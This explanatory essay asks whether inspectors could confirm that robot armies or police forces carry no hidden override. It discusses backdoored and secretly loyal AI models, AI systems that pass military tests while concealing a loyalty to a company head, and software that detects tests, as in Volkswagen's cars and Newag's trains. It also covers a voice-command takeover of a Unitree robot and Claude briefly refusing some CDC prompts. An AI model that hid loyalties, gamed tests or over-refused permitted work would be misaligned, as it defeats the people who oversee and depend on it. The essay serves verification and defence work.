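# Whether humans could verify that a robot army or police force has no hidden override

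## What a hidden override is and why a robot force raises the question

A hidden override is any concealed means by which someone outside the lawful chain of command can control or disable a group of robots. That person or group might be an engineer at the manufacturer, a foreign intelligence service, or an official with no legal authority over the force. An override in warehouse robots would be an expensive nuisance, but army and police robots may carry weapons, and an override could turn them against the people or the government they serve. Checking that no override exists is a job for inspectors, who need methods from computer security, chip testing and machine learning, and some practices from arms control.

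A trigger is the input or condition that switches on a dormant behaviour, called the payload. The trigger can be a phrase, an image, a date, a place or a sequence of events. A backdoor is a trigger and its payload, planted in code, a chip or a trained model that otherwise behaves normally. The principal is the person or organisation whose interests a system serves.

### Three overrides from fiction

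Many people first met the idea of a hidden override in *Star Wars*. The Republic's clone soldiers fight for years beside the Jedi, the order of knights who command them, until the head of state, Chancellor Palpatine, issues Order 66 and the clones turn their guns on their commanders. They obey because their makers placed an organic chip in each of them at the embryo stage. In the episode that Lucasfilm summarises in its *Orders Episode Gallery*, a trooper called Fives finds the chip while looking into a friend's death. The scientist responsible claims it is a harmless restraint on violent behaviour. Fives then gets a hearing before Palpatine, who is behind the plot, and a Jedi accompanying Fives hands over two samples of the chip, one healthy and one degraded. Palpatine accuses Fives of attempted murder and returns the samples to the scientist. After soldiers shoot Fives dead, Palpatine announces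 that his own doctors have found a parasite. As Baver points out in *The Clone Wars Rewatch Orders*, even the two men Fives trusts most, Captain Rex and Anakin Skywalker, do not believe him. When the order comes, Rex fights the chip just long enough to give one Jedi a small clue, as the official commentary *The Clone Wars Rewatch Shattered* describes.

Fives's technical inspection succeeds in this story. He finds the chip and has the right theory about it. He still fails because the manufacturer supplies an innocent explanation, the evidence goes back to the manufacturer, and the only authority he can appeal to is the person who benefits from the chip.

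In *RoboCop* (1987), the hidden override is a vendor's private exemption from a product it sells to the public. Detroit hands its police department to a corporation, Omni Consumer Products, which builds a cyborg officer with three directives to serve the public trust, protect the innocent and uphold the law. A fourth, classified directive forbids action against any company executive. It lies dormant until the officer tries to arrest the company's senior president, then disables the officer until the chairman fires the president. The directive needs no outside signal because the machine itself recognises the situation that triggers it.

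In the *Battlestar Galactica* miniseries (2003), a foreign enemy installs the override. An agent of the Cylons, a race of machines, seduces a defence scientist and uses him to get into the military's computers. According to Battlestar Wiki, she plants backdoors in a navigation program used across the fleet, so that the attackers can shut ships down by remote command. Through one contractor and one shared program, the Cylons reach nearly every ship. The *Galactica* survives because her crew never loaded the program they had received, and because her old computers had never been on a network.

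### Four kinds of override

Real overrides could take four forms, and the stories match some of them better than others.

A remote command channel lets an outsider send orders without the lawful commanders' knowledge. It might be an undocumented radio receiver, a maintenance login left open, or an update server controlled by unauthorized people. It works only while messages get through, so inspectors can search for the receiver and monitor the traffic.

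A backdoor in code or chips stays inactive inside the robot until something triggers it. Directive 4 is a backdoor in code, triggered by a condition. The Cylon program combines a backdoor with a remote command, as real attackers might. In either case, the backdoor is in a particular place, some lines of a program or a patch of circuitry, where a sufficiently patient inspector could in principle find it.

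A backdoor in a trained model has no single location, because the trigger and the payload are spread across the millions or billions of numbers that make up the neural network. Order 66 involves a physical chip, but the clones behave more like a model with a backdoor, since they serve normally for years until one phrase completely changes their behaviour.

A secret loyalty is a trained disposition to covertly serve one person's or group's interests, with no single fixed trigger or payload. Such a system would work out from the circumstances when and how to help its principal. None of the three stories contains a secret loyalty, and they may mislead readers because each gives the investigator an object to find.

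An emergency stop can do much of what a hidden override does, including halting every robot in a fleet at once, and a sensible buyer will insist on having one. It differs from a hidden override because the owner has authorized it and knows that it exists, what it does, and who holds the keys. If there is a second set of keys that the owner doesn't know about, the stop is a remote command channel. Dependence on an outside supplier is an intermediate case. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) reports that the satellite internet service Starlink blocked the Russian military's use of its terminals in February 2026. Ukraine steers many of its ground robots over the same service. A private company outside any chain of command can therefore disable a good part of a robot force, but everyone involved knows this, so inspectors need no special methods to find the dependence.

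### Why soldiers are a check and copied robots may not be

Anyone who wants to use troops against a parliament needs the troops to obey. In Moscow in August 1991, a committee of senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB (the security service), tried to remove President Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into the capital. Boris Yeltsin, president of the Russian republic, held out in its parliament building. The Moscow Times' *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (2011) includes an account by Pavel Grachev, who commanded the airborne forces. He said that a deputy defence minister ordered him to arrest Yeltsin on the evening of 19 August, that he and all his deputies refused, and that the commander of Alpha, the KGB's elite special forces, agreed to refuse as well. In an interview reported by the Associated Press in the Los Angeles Times' *Yeltsin Says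 Yes to 20 Men*, Yeltsin said that the following night superiors called in about 20 Alpha commanders one at a time and threatened them with court martial and execution, but each refused. The plotters postponed the assault four times, from 6 p.m. to 3 a.m., and never carried it out.

Both men had reasons to tell it that way. Grachev had joined planning sessions for the coup earlier in the month, and he later testified that he kept his doubts to himself at the 20 August meeting to plan the assault. The generals brought the tanks into Moscow with no sign of dissent. The defence minister himself ordered the halt, after a report on the size of the crowd around the building. August 1991 is therefore poor evidence of a mutiny, but better evidence that officers who were willing to move their units into the city balked at using them on people, and that the plotters could not tell who would obey.

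A robot force might have none of this friction. Thousands of machines may run identical copies of one controller (the software that controls what the robot does), and identical copies in the same situation respond to an order in the same way. Suppose each of 20 human commanders has a one-in-ten chance of refusing an unlawful order, independently of the others. The probability that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. If a controller with a one-in-ten chance of rejecting the order is copied into 20 robots, the probability of any refusal is still 10 per cent, and it would be the same with 20,000 robots. Real officers watch one another, which makes their choices less independent and lowers the 88 per cent, but probably not to 10 per cent.

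Copying also has advantages. If designers manage to build a sound refusal into one controller, every copy has it, and an inspector who can establish that the copies are identical needs to study only one.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar base *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, on this difference between soldiers and machines. They argue that mature democracies rarely see military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. Robots that fully replace soldiers would remove the need for anyone's cooperation.

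A hidden override could begin inside an AI company, long before an army buys anything. The head of the company might replace many of the human researchers with AI systems that obey him, then tell those systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, and in time one of them would go into military robots. The models could work hard to pass the army's tests. The army's auditors might miss the loyalty because their AI tools are weaker than the company's, or because the company does not let them see the training data and the model's internal workings. In the worst case, only the company that built the system would have the expertise to vet it.

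The plotter would not need the whole army. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, whose thesis is that a military coup succeeds by convincing each unit that the others have already accepted it. If that is right, Davidson said, a coup could succeed with 10 per cent of a robot force secretly loyal to the plotter, provided that the other 90 per cent do nothing in a constitutional crisis. This is a problem for designers because doing nothing in a crisis will look to them like the cautious setting.

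There are good reasons to doubt that this is likely or close. The main one, from Forethought, is that each step depends on AI far more capable than anything that existed in April 2025, and on armies that have handed real force over to fully autonomous machines. The three researchers judged that it would have been very difficult at that time to plant a secret loyalty in a prominent AI system without anyone noticing, because the training takes a lot of technical work. Models that developers had trained to deceive did so in basic ways that were easy to discover. Detection methods may also improve as fast as concealment methods. Secrecy may not be the main danger, either. Davidson said in the AXRP interview that, under current US law, it might be completely legal to program military robots simply to follow the commander-in-chief. A president with such a force would not need a hidden override,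 and an inspector looking for one would find nothing wrong.

The argument for urgency is that someone at an AI company might plant an override years before an army or police force buys the robots, so inspection methods have to be ready before the robots are. This holds even if the full scenario seems far-fetched, because cruder overrides, such as an undisclosed maintenance login, require neither advanced AI nor autonomous robots.

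### Robots in service in late 2026

Most armed ground robots still have a person at the controls. Ukraine has several thousand ground robots, by Noone's account, and they carried out more than 25,000 missions in August 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. They became known for carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded, but some now fight. North of Dobropillya, operators used three aerial drones and two ground robots to kill a five-man Russian squad. Russian sources counted 28 armed ground robots in one assault near Lyman, which they say they repelled, according to Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Driving is becoming automatic. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, describes a ground robot that drove itself almost 20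 kilometres along a route troops had already scanned. Another brigade tried an AI navigation module on a 17-hour combat mission in August, but the manufacturer is still working on movement without an operator, communications or GPS, according to Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026). Autonomy has gone further in the air. Ukrainian investigators believe that AI chose the final target of a small Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July, according to a New York Times report cited in Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). President Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027, according to Kakissis (2026), in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*. Police have mostly used remotely driven robots for bomb disposal and reconnaissance, though in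 2016 police in Dallas used one to kill a gunman with an explosive charge.

### The layers of a robot

In a remotely controlled robot, the obvious places for an override are the radio link and the command system. As navigation and target selection move onto the robot itself, its trained model becomes another possible place. A complete inspection has to cover every layer, because a fault in one can compromise the robot even if the others are sound.

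| Layer | What it does | What an override could do there |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Cameras, thermal imagers, microphones and satellite positioning take in the surroundings | Let a trigger in: a symbol, a sound, a location |
| Chips | Execute every instruction | Alter results when a rare condition arises |
| Firmware | Starts the chips and drives the motors, radio and cameras | Run underneath the software that inspectors usually read |
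| Operating system | Shares the computer among programs and controls what each may touch | Keep a concealed account or permission |
| Trained model | Turns sensor data into judgements such as "path blocked" or "armed person" | Hold a backdoor or a secret loyalty |
| Radio link | Carries orders, video and updates | Accept commands from a stranger |
| Command system | Lets people assign missions from servers and consoles | Send a false order to every robot through the proper channel |

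These layers usually come from different suppliers. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that the Russian drone of 6 July ran on a small Nvidia computer that the company does not sell in Russia but that buyers can find on resale markets. An army that obtains its chips that way knows little about who has handled them. Layers also mix written rules with AI judgement. In the navigation module that Militarnyi describes, AI assesses whether a path is passable, and a predefined algorithm then determines whether the vehicle may proceed and what it does if it cannot. An inspector can read the algorithm, but the AI part is harder to inspect because of what a trained model is made of.

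A trained model is a very large calculation. Its basic unit multiplies each input by a number, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs, perhaps the brightness of points in a camera image. The w's and the b are the weights. A large model has billions of them, and they aren't written by hand but adjusted a little at a time in training until the outputs suit the trainers. An inspector can look at every weight and still not know what the model will do when a particular symbol comes into view.

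Inspectors have good tools for checking that two files are the same. A cryptographic hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string, called a hash. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters. Changing a single weight in the file produces a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. A digital signature also shows who approved the file. The signer combines the hash with a secret key to produce a code, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. A robot can then reject any update that lacks the army's signature.

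These tools let an inspector who has studied one controller check that the other 9,999 robots hold the same file. They don't show whether the file is safe, because a manufacturer can plant a backdoor before signing and the signature will still be valid. A robot with a corrupted chip might also report the correct hash while running something else. Engineers try to address this with attestation, in which the device signs cryptographic evidence of the software and weights it is running.

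### What "reliably verify" would mean

The claim that a fleet "has no hidden override" is hard to assess because every check covers some hiding places but not others. It becomes testable once it includes a level of confidence, an adversary and a date, as in "We are 99 per cent confident that none of these 5,000 robots, as delivered on 1 March, contains a remote command channel that a single dishonest employee of the manufacturer could have planted."

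Whether evidence can rule out a hidden override depends most on who might have installed it. An employee acting alone has to get a backdoor past colleagues and code reviewers, but the head of the same company can choose the reviewers. A foreign state may control the factory that makes the chips, and a head of government may appoint the inspectors, which was the problem Fives faced. Evidence that convincingly rules out a backdoor installed by the employee can be worthless for ruling out one installed by the others.

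Access limits how much confidence an inspector can justify. With black-box access, inspectors can only give the robot inputs and watch what it does. With white-box access, they can also read the code, the weights and the model's internal activity. The date of the inspection also matters, because one software update can replace everything the inspectors examined, and because attackers and inspectors both get better tools over time.

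How much confidence is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If each robot in a fleet of 5,000 independently had a 1 per cent chance of a flaw, about 50 would be flawed, and the other 4,950 could probably contain them. If they all ran copies of one controller, and that controller had a 1 per cent chance of a flaw, there would be a 1 per cent chance that all 5,000 were flawed.

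## What testing a robot's behaviour can and cannot show

The most direct way to look for a hidden override is to put a robot through many situations and watch what it does. This needs only black-box access, and an army can do it without the manufacturer's help. If a robot turns its weapon on its own commander in one simulated patrol out of a million, inspectors have found a fault, and they can rerun that patrol until they understand it. A million clean patrols are much weaker evidence that no fault exists, because they show only what the robot did in those situations. To prove by testing alone that no fault exists, inspectors would have to try every situation the robot could meet, and every sequence of events that might lead up to it.

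### How much a run of clean trials proves

Statisticians use a rule of thumb here. Suppose a robot fails with probability p in each trial, independently of the other trials. The probability that n trials in a row come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. An inspector who has seen n clean trials can ask how large p could be before such a run became a 5 per cent fluke:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, and ln 0.05 ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n. This result, called the rule of three, means that after n trials without a failure, the inspector can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 99 per cent confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

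After 10,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.03 per cent. If 5,000 robots each have 1,000 encounters a day with people or vehicles, that rate would mean up to 1,500 failures a day across the fleet's 5 million encounters. Lowering that limit to one failure a day would take 15 million clean trials. A fast simulator could run that many, but the result would apply to real streets only as far as the simulator resembles them.

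The rule also assumes that the inspector's trials are representative of the encounters the robots will have in service. Ten thousand trials in daylight give no bound on the failure rate in fog. For accidental faults, the remedy is better sampling, such as recording real patrols and replaying them. Better sampling does not help against an attacker who deliberately picks a trigger that the trials will not include, because the robots will then pass every trial, however many the inspector runs. In ordinary service, the fleet may even fail in far fewer than 0.03 per cent of its encounters for years, until someone sends the trigger and all 5,000 robots fail together.

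An attacker will want a trigger that never occurs by accident, because accidental activations would expose the override. A trigger that turned up by chance in one encounter in a million would go off about five times a day in this fleet, yet 10,000 random trials would have only a 1 per cent chance of including it. The attacker's trigger would be rarer still, so random trials will almost certainly miss it.

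### Searching for the trigger

Inspectors could find some triggers by searching systematically instead of sampling. Testing a robot with its clock set to each date in the next 20 years would take about 7,300 runs. Combining those dates with 24 hours and 100,000 squares on a map gives 17.5 billion cases, which a simulator running a million tests a second would finish in under five hours. The inspectors would still have to guess that the trigger consisted of a date, an hour and a place, and the payload would have to show up quickly enough for them to notice.

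A secret override code can be too long to find by trying every possibility. A 64-bit code, the length of eight typed characters, has 2⁶⁴ possible values, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. At a million simulated tests a second, trying them all would take about 585,000 years. A million simulators working together would cut that to seven months, but the attacker could cancel the gain by making the code 20 bits longer. A spoken code can be just as hard to find, since five words picked at random from a vocabulary of 10,000 can form 10²⁰ different sequences. If testers have white-box access to a neural network, meaning they can inspect its internal workings, they can use automated methods that search more efficiently than trying inputs one at a time.

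### Volkswagen's emissions software

Volkswagen and its sister brands sold about 590,000 diesel vehicles from model years 2009 to 2016 in the United States with software that turned on the full emissions controls only during official tests. Regulators call such software a defeat device. In normal driving, the vehicles emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

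The official test was easy to recognise because it was public and always the same. The car stands on rollers in a laboratory and follows a prescribed sequence of speeds. The main American version lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 17.77 kilometres. *How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, explains how the engine software exploited this. When the engine started, the software checked that certain temperatures and the air pressure were within set limits. It then compared the distance travelled and the time elapsed with pairs of stored curves, several of which closely followed a known test. Once the car had strayed outside every pair, the software ruled out a test and switched to the dirtier settings. Some versions from December 2014 also checked whether the steering wheel had turned more than 20 degrees, which is unnecessary on rollers. In doubtful cases the software kept emissions low,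 so a mistake could reduce performance but would not make the car fail a test. The manufacturer's documents called this the "customer-specific acoustic condition", which an inspector skimming the contents would probably assume was about engine noise.

Official checks missed Volkswagen's defeat devices for years. According to Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, carmakers had to test cars already on the road, and the EPA tested a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory, but neither programme revealed a problem. The devices came to light through a wider study of diesel pollution by the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nonprofit research group. The ICCT had seen reports that some European diesels passed their tests but polluted far more on the road, and it hired engineers at West Virginia University to take measurements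 in America.

Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, fitted portable instruments to three diesels and drove them over five routes in California. They also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways, between California and Washington State. On the road, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both had stayed under the limit on the official test cycle in a California state laboratory. The third car met the standard except on hilly rural roads. The engineers did not name the cars and warned against drawing general conclusions from three vehicles. WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) confirmed that the two worst were Volkswagens.

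The road measurements showed a gap between test and road but not its cause, so an innocent explanation remained possible. Volkswagen initially told regulators that the cause was a software problem that a voluntary recall would fix, according to Yacobucci. It admitted to the defeat device only later, and in January 2017 agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. The EPA had already changed its testing. A week after the agency publicly accused Volkswagen, its compliance director warned carmakers in a letter, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (Bunker, 2015), to expect extra tests under any conditions that a car might reasonably meet in normal use. The ICCT has since published *Catching defeat devices*, which sets out a seven-step method for exposing the devices through systematic vehicle testing.

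Contag and colleagues found the exact conditions under which the software changed its behaviour, which the road tests could not show. They built a program to search firmware for the stored curves and ran it successfully on 924 versions, taking under two minutes each on average. It found the defeat device in 406 of them, though in 73 of those every curve was switched off. This is a strong result for white-box inspection, but the program searched for a pattern its builders already understood, partly from confidential engineering documents that car-tuning enthusiasts trade online. They also found, by hand, what they identified as a defeat device in a diesel Fiat. The automated search was not designed to detect this device, which used a timer instead of curves.

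A robot's designer could write a similar check to detect an army's proving ground, and a trained model might learn to recognise tests without anyone writing one. Inspectors can respond as the EPA did, by varying the tests and measuring the robots during real work.

### The Newag trains

Several Polish railway companies found that their Impuls trains, built by the Polish manufacturer Newag, often would not move after independent workshops had serviced them. One workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS), hired members of Dragon Sector, a group of security researchers, to find out why. The researchers copied the software from the trains' controllers and decompiled it, translating the machine code back into something a person can follow.

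Woźniak reports in *Newag admits* that the researchers found conditions that locked the trains. Some trains locked after standing still for 21 days, and others when satellite positioning placed them inside areas matching the sites of independent workshops. One train locked itself on 21 November and 21 December each year and unlocked on the first of the following month. An independent workshop had planned to service that train in November 2021. The rail news site RAILTARGET reports that another function was supposed to stop the train after a million kilometres. Poland's computer emergency response team judged the researchers' conclusions trustworthy.

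Newag denies installing any locks. Its spokesman told Woźniak that the company knew of no such code ever existing and that its own source code contained no such function. In December 2023 the company suggested that competitors might have tampered with the software. In its later lawsuit, however, Newag states that Dragon Sector's experts installed no modified software. That clears the researchers of planting the locks, but it does not prove who did. Woźniak, who plainly sides with the researchers, also points out that a separate system in the driver's cab apparently displayed a copyright warning when a train moved after standing for 21 days, the same period as in the controllers.

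Newag sued SPS and the researchers in Warsaw for defamation and copyright infringement, and SPS prepared a counterclaim, according to Krechetov and Savenkova (2024) in *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins*. At the first hearing, in August 2024, the judge refused Newag's request to close the trial to the public. Techdirt's *Train Maker Sues Hackers For Exposing Dodgy Efforts To Make Train Repairs* describes claims in two courts, for $1.7 million and $1.36 million. It is unclear whether either court had ruled by late 2026.

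Trains in Poland need certified software to run on public tracks, so certification either missed the locks or never covered the version that contained them. Certification also made one lock harder to remove. The researchers unlocked most of the trains by changing stored settings, which did not alter the certified program. The date-based lock was in the program itself, and removing it would have required recertifying the software, so they left that train as it was. An army that found an override in a certified robot could also have to choose between running software it knows is bad and withdrawing its robots until the replacement is certified.

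### An override meant to be used once

Volkswagen's software limited the cars' emissions during a test lasting about half an hour but could let them rise the rest of the time, so anyone who measured the cars outside the test had a good chance of catching it. An override in a robot force can leave the robots behaving normally every day except the one when it is used. Until then, monitoring them on real patrols would produce the same clean record as testing them on a proving ground.

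The train with the date locks comes closer to this. It ran normally for about 344 days a year, so a test on one randomly chosen day would have had a 94 per cent chance of finding nothing. People noticed anyway, because the lock came back every year and other trains kept breaking down too. SPS would have had little reason to pay for months of reverse engineering on trains that worked. Commercial cheating tends to leave this sort of trail because it makes money only if it happens repeatedly. Even so, with several hundred thousand cars breaking emissions limits every day, about six years passed between the first American models and the EPA's accusation. The organisers of a coup might need their override for only one night, so there might be no such trail to notice beforehand.

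Anyone who planted an override would need to know after every software update whether the trigger still worked, and trying it on a robot in service would risk leaving evidence. An insider at the manufacturer could test it on a private copy, but an outsider might have to either leave it untested or risk being noticed. Armies can increase that risk by keeping complete records of what their robots do, out of the manufacturer's reach, and by investigating every odd movement or unexplained shutdown. They would also need the legal right to take the software apart when something looks wrong. That right is worth writing into the purchase contract, because the Polish train maker Newag sued the researchers who examined its trains' software.

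## Remote access and software updates

Every robot force openly has an override in its command link, which lets commanders move the robots, halt them or aim their weapons. Anyone else who can send orders that the robots accept can do the same. Software updates give slower but deeper control, because an update can change how the robots respond to every later order. Inspectors have to find out who can use the remote command channels that the manufacturer has disclosed, and then search for any that it has not.

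### Control rests with whoever holds the keys

A robot cannot identify the person at the console, so it obeys a message only if the message's digital signature matches one of the public keys stored in the robot. In practice, the people who hold the secret keys command the force, even if the law gives command to someone else. For example, a contractor's technician with a copy of a key may be able to stop every robot, even if the defence minister has no access to a key and cannot stop any.

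To send an order to a group of patrol robots, an officer might choose the robots, the task and an expiry time on a console, which adds a serial number higher than that of any earlier order. A signing device, ideally a sealed module that never releases the secret key, computes a signature over the whole message. Radio relays or satellites carry the message to the robots. Each robot checks that the signature matches a key it trusts and that the holder of that key may give this kind of order. It also checks that the message is addressed to it, has not expired and carries a new serial number. The controller acts only after all these checks pass, and the robot records the order in its log.

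A serial number on each order stops an enemy from recording a genuine order to withdraw and broadcasting it again in the middle of a battle. An expiry time stops someone from holding an order back and releasing it a week later. Signatures do not stop a relay from delaying or dropping messages, so an army that depends on Starlink is vulnerable to delayed or lost orders even if nobody can forge them. If the robots halt whenever they lose contact, anyone with a strong enough jammer can also halt them.

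An update goes through more hands than an order does, and most of them belong to the supplier.

| Step | What happens | Where an outsider or the supplier could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The supplier changes the code or trains new weights | An employee, or the company itself, adds a backdoor |
| Building | The supplier's computers turn the source code into a program file | An intruder on those computers alters the file |
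| Signing | A signing device approves the file | A thief with a copy of the key approves a different file |
| Acceptance | The army tests the update and adds its own signature | The update behaves well only during tests, or the contract lets the supplier skip this step |
| Sending | A server or a technician delivers the file | An intruder sends a few chosen robots a different file that also has a valid signature |
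| Checking | The robot verifies the signatures and refuses versions older than its own | A flaw in the checking program lets an unsigned file through |
| Installing | The robot writes the file to spare storage, restarts and switches over | Someone with a maintenance login changes the software directly |

A signature protects an update file only between the signing device and the robot, and only if the file enters by a route where a program checks the signature. Forging a signature is so difficult that attackers usually try to bypass the check or steal a signing key.

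With white-box access, inspectors can list every public key the robot trusts and every program on it that listens for messages. If the robot trusts five keys and the army can name the owners of only four, the inspectors would need to investigate the fifth. They cannot learn from the robot how many people have copies of a secret key, because copying a key leaves no trace on the robot. To find that out, they need the signing device's records and some reason to believe those records are accurate. An army can reduce the problem by splitting each key among several people, so that none of them can sign an order alone.

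### Undocumented entrances in Unitree's robots

Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, sells four-legged and humanoid robots cheaply enough that many university laboratories own them. In March 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre and a colleague described an undocumented service on Unitree's Go1 robot dog. Whenever the robot had an internet connection, the service opened a tunnel for remote access through another company's cloud platform. Anyone with the platform's management key could see which robots were online, look through their cameras and take control of them. The researchers obtained a key and counted about 1,900 robots that had connected at some point, including some on university networks.

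Unitree called the tunnel a security vulnerability in a discontinued product. It said that hackers had illegally obtained the management key, and that it had since changed the key and shut down the service. The researchers could read the robot's software, watch it connect and see the platform's list of devices, but they could not determine from this why the tunnel was there, because the same software can be used for customer support or sabotage. The Go1's owners did not know about the tunnel, which is enough to make it a remote command channel, whatever Unitree intended.

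In September 2025 Makris and Finisterre published a second weakness, in the Bluetooth service for connecting several newer Unitree models, including two humanoids, to Wi-Fi. The robots all shared the same built-in cryptographic keys, so anyone who extracted the keys from one robot could get into the others. An attacker within Bluetooth range could gain complete control of a robot, which could then attack other robots nearby. Unitree said it had fixed most of the problems and would send out updates.

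The flaw looks like careless engineering, but it would be as useful to an attacker as a deliberate backdoor. Comparing files between robots of the same model would not reveal it, because they would all have it. The researchers found it by reading how the software handled Bluetooth messages. Monitoring only the robots' internet traffic would have missed it, since the attack did not need the internet.

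DARKNAVY, a Chinese security research group, demonstrated another way to take over a robot at the GEEKCon security event in Shanghai in 2025. According to press reports, its members took control of a Unitree humanoid by speaking to it, exploiting a flaw in the AI agent that handles voice commands. The captured robot then passed the attack by short-range radio to a second robot that had no network connection, and one of the robots knocked down a dummy on the demonstrators' command. If a language model acts on what a robot's sensors pick up, inspectors have to include the microphone, and probably the cameras, in their list of possible entry points. The demonstration proved that one such route existed on one product, but it could not show how many others there were, and a failed attempt would not have shown that there were none.

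### Testing for a supplier's access

In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in the Oslo region, tested two electric buses for remote access at an isolated site inside a mountain, where it could control every signal. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was an older one from the Dutch manufacturer VDL. The VDL bus could not receive software updates remotely. Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network for updates and diagnostics, and this access extended to the system that controls the battery and power supply. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras were not connected to the internet, so Ruter concluded that they could not send pictures to anyone outside.

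By testing the bus in isolation, Ruter could see which connections it tried to make and which systems those connections could reach. Ruter did not find that Yutong had ever misused its access, and Yutong said that it followed the law and used the data for maintenance. The test also could not show what a future update might contain. Ruter responded sensibly to these limits by planning tougher requirements for future purchases, firewalls under local control, and a delay on incoming signals so that its staff could inspect updates before they reached the buses.

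The method would miss a receiver that transmits nothing until it receives a secret signal, unless inspectors happened to send that signal while watching the vehicle in a radio-quiet place. This limitation matters more for armies than for bus companies. Inspectors might still find the receiver by tracing the vehicle's antennas and circuits.

Nobody has published a comparable test of the F-35, the American fighter aircraft that many allied air forces fly. In March 2025, after the United States paused military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine, European politicians and commentators asked whether Washington could switch off European F-35s. The American office that runs the programme said there was no kill switch, and Belgium's chief of defence said the F-35 was not a remote-controlled aircraft. No public evidence contradicts them, but both had reasons to reassure people, and the United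 States has withheld the full source code from most of its partners, so foreign buyers cannot easily check.

Buyers depend on the United States for software updates, spare parts and much of the mission data, the files that help the aircraft recognise enemy radars and missiles. If Washington cut these off, the aircraft could still take off the next morning but would become less effective over the following weeks and months. This dependence is publicly known, like Ukraine's dependence on Starlink, so it is not a hidden override. It could still give an American president much of the power that people feared a switch would provide.

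### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most thorough public argument over a military supplier's control over its product concerns Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California, describes how the dispute arose. (The Department of War is the government's current name for the Department of Defense.) Anthropic's terms for the department allowed work such as offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these contractual limits and could not directly see how the department used the model.

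In autumn 2025 the Department of War asked Anthropic for a clause permitting all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told the company that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department, and gave it until 27 February 2026 to accept. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate statutes, which is why two courts heard the dispute.

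The department's technical case came from a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation if it felt that someone had crossed its red lines. The department, he argued, would then be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that his doubts grew after an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

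Michael's worry is reasonable for any army. A supplier that trains its product and cares how it is used has a possible motive for interfering and the means to do it. Training choices can also hinder a government unintentionally. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency's suppliers to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency suspected malice.

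Anthropic said that it had no back door or remote kill switch, and two of its senior staff explained why in written declarations. The company delivers a finished model to the department or one of its main contractors. The model is then static, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or read users' prompts. To change it, Anthropic must train a new model that completely replaces the old one. The department and outside cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it in operations. The military version runs with a monitoring program that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the program cannot affect the model.

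The government offered no evidence against this account, and it changed its case during the lawsuit. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from model updates. The government's lawyers later told Lin that real-time access to deployed models "is not DoW's true concern", and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version to reflect the company's moral and policy judgements. In her ruling of 27 August, Lin wrote that Anthropic undisputedly had no backdoor access, and that the government had conceded that the company's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

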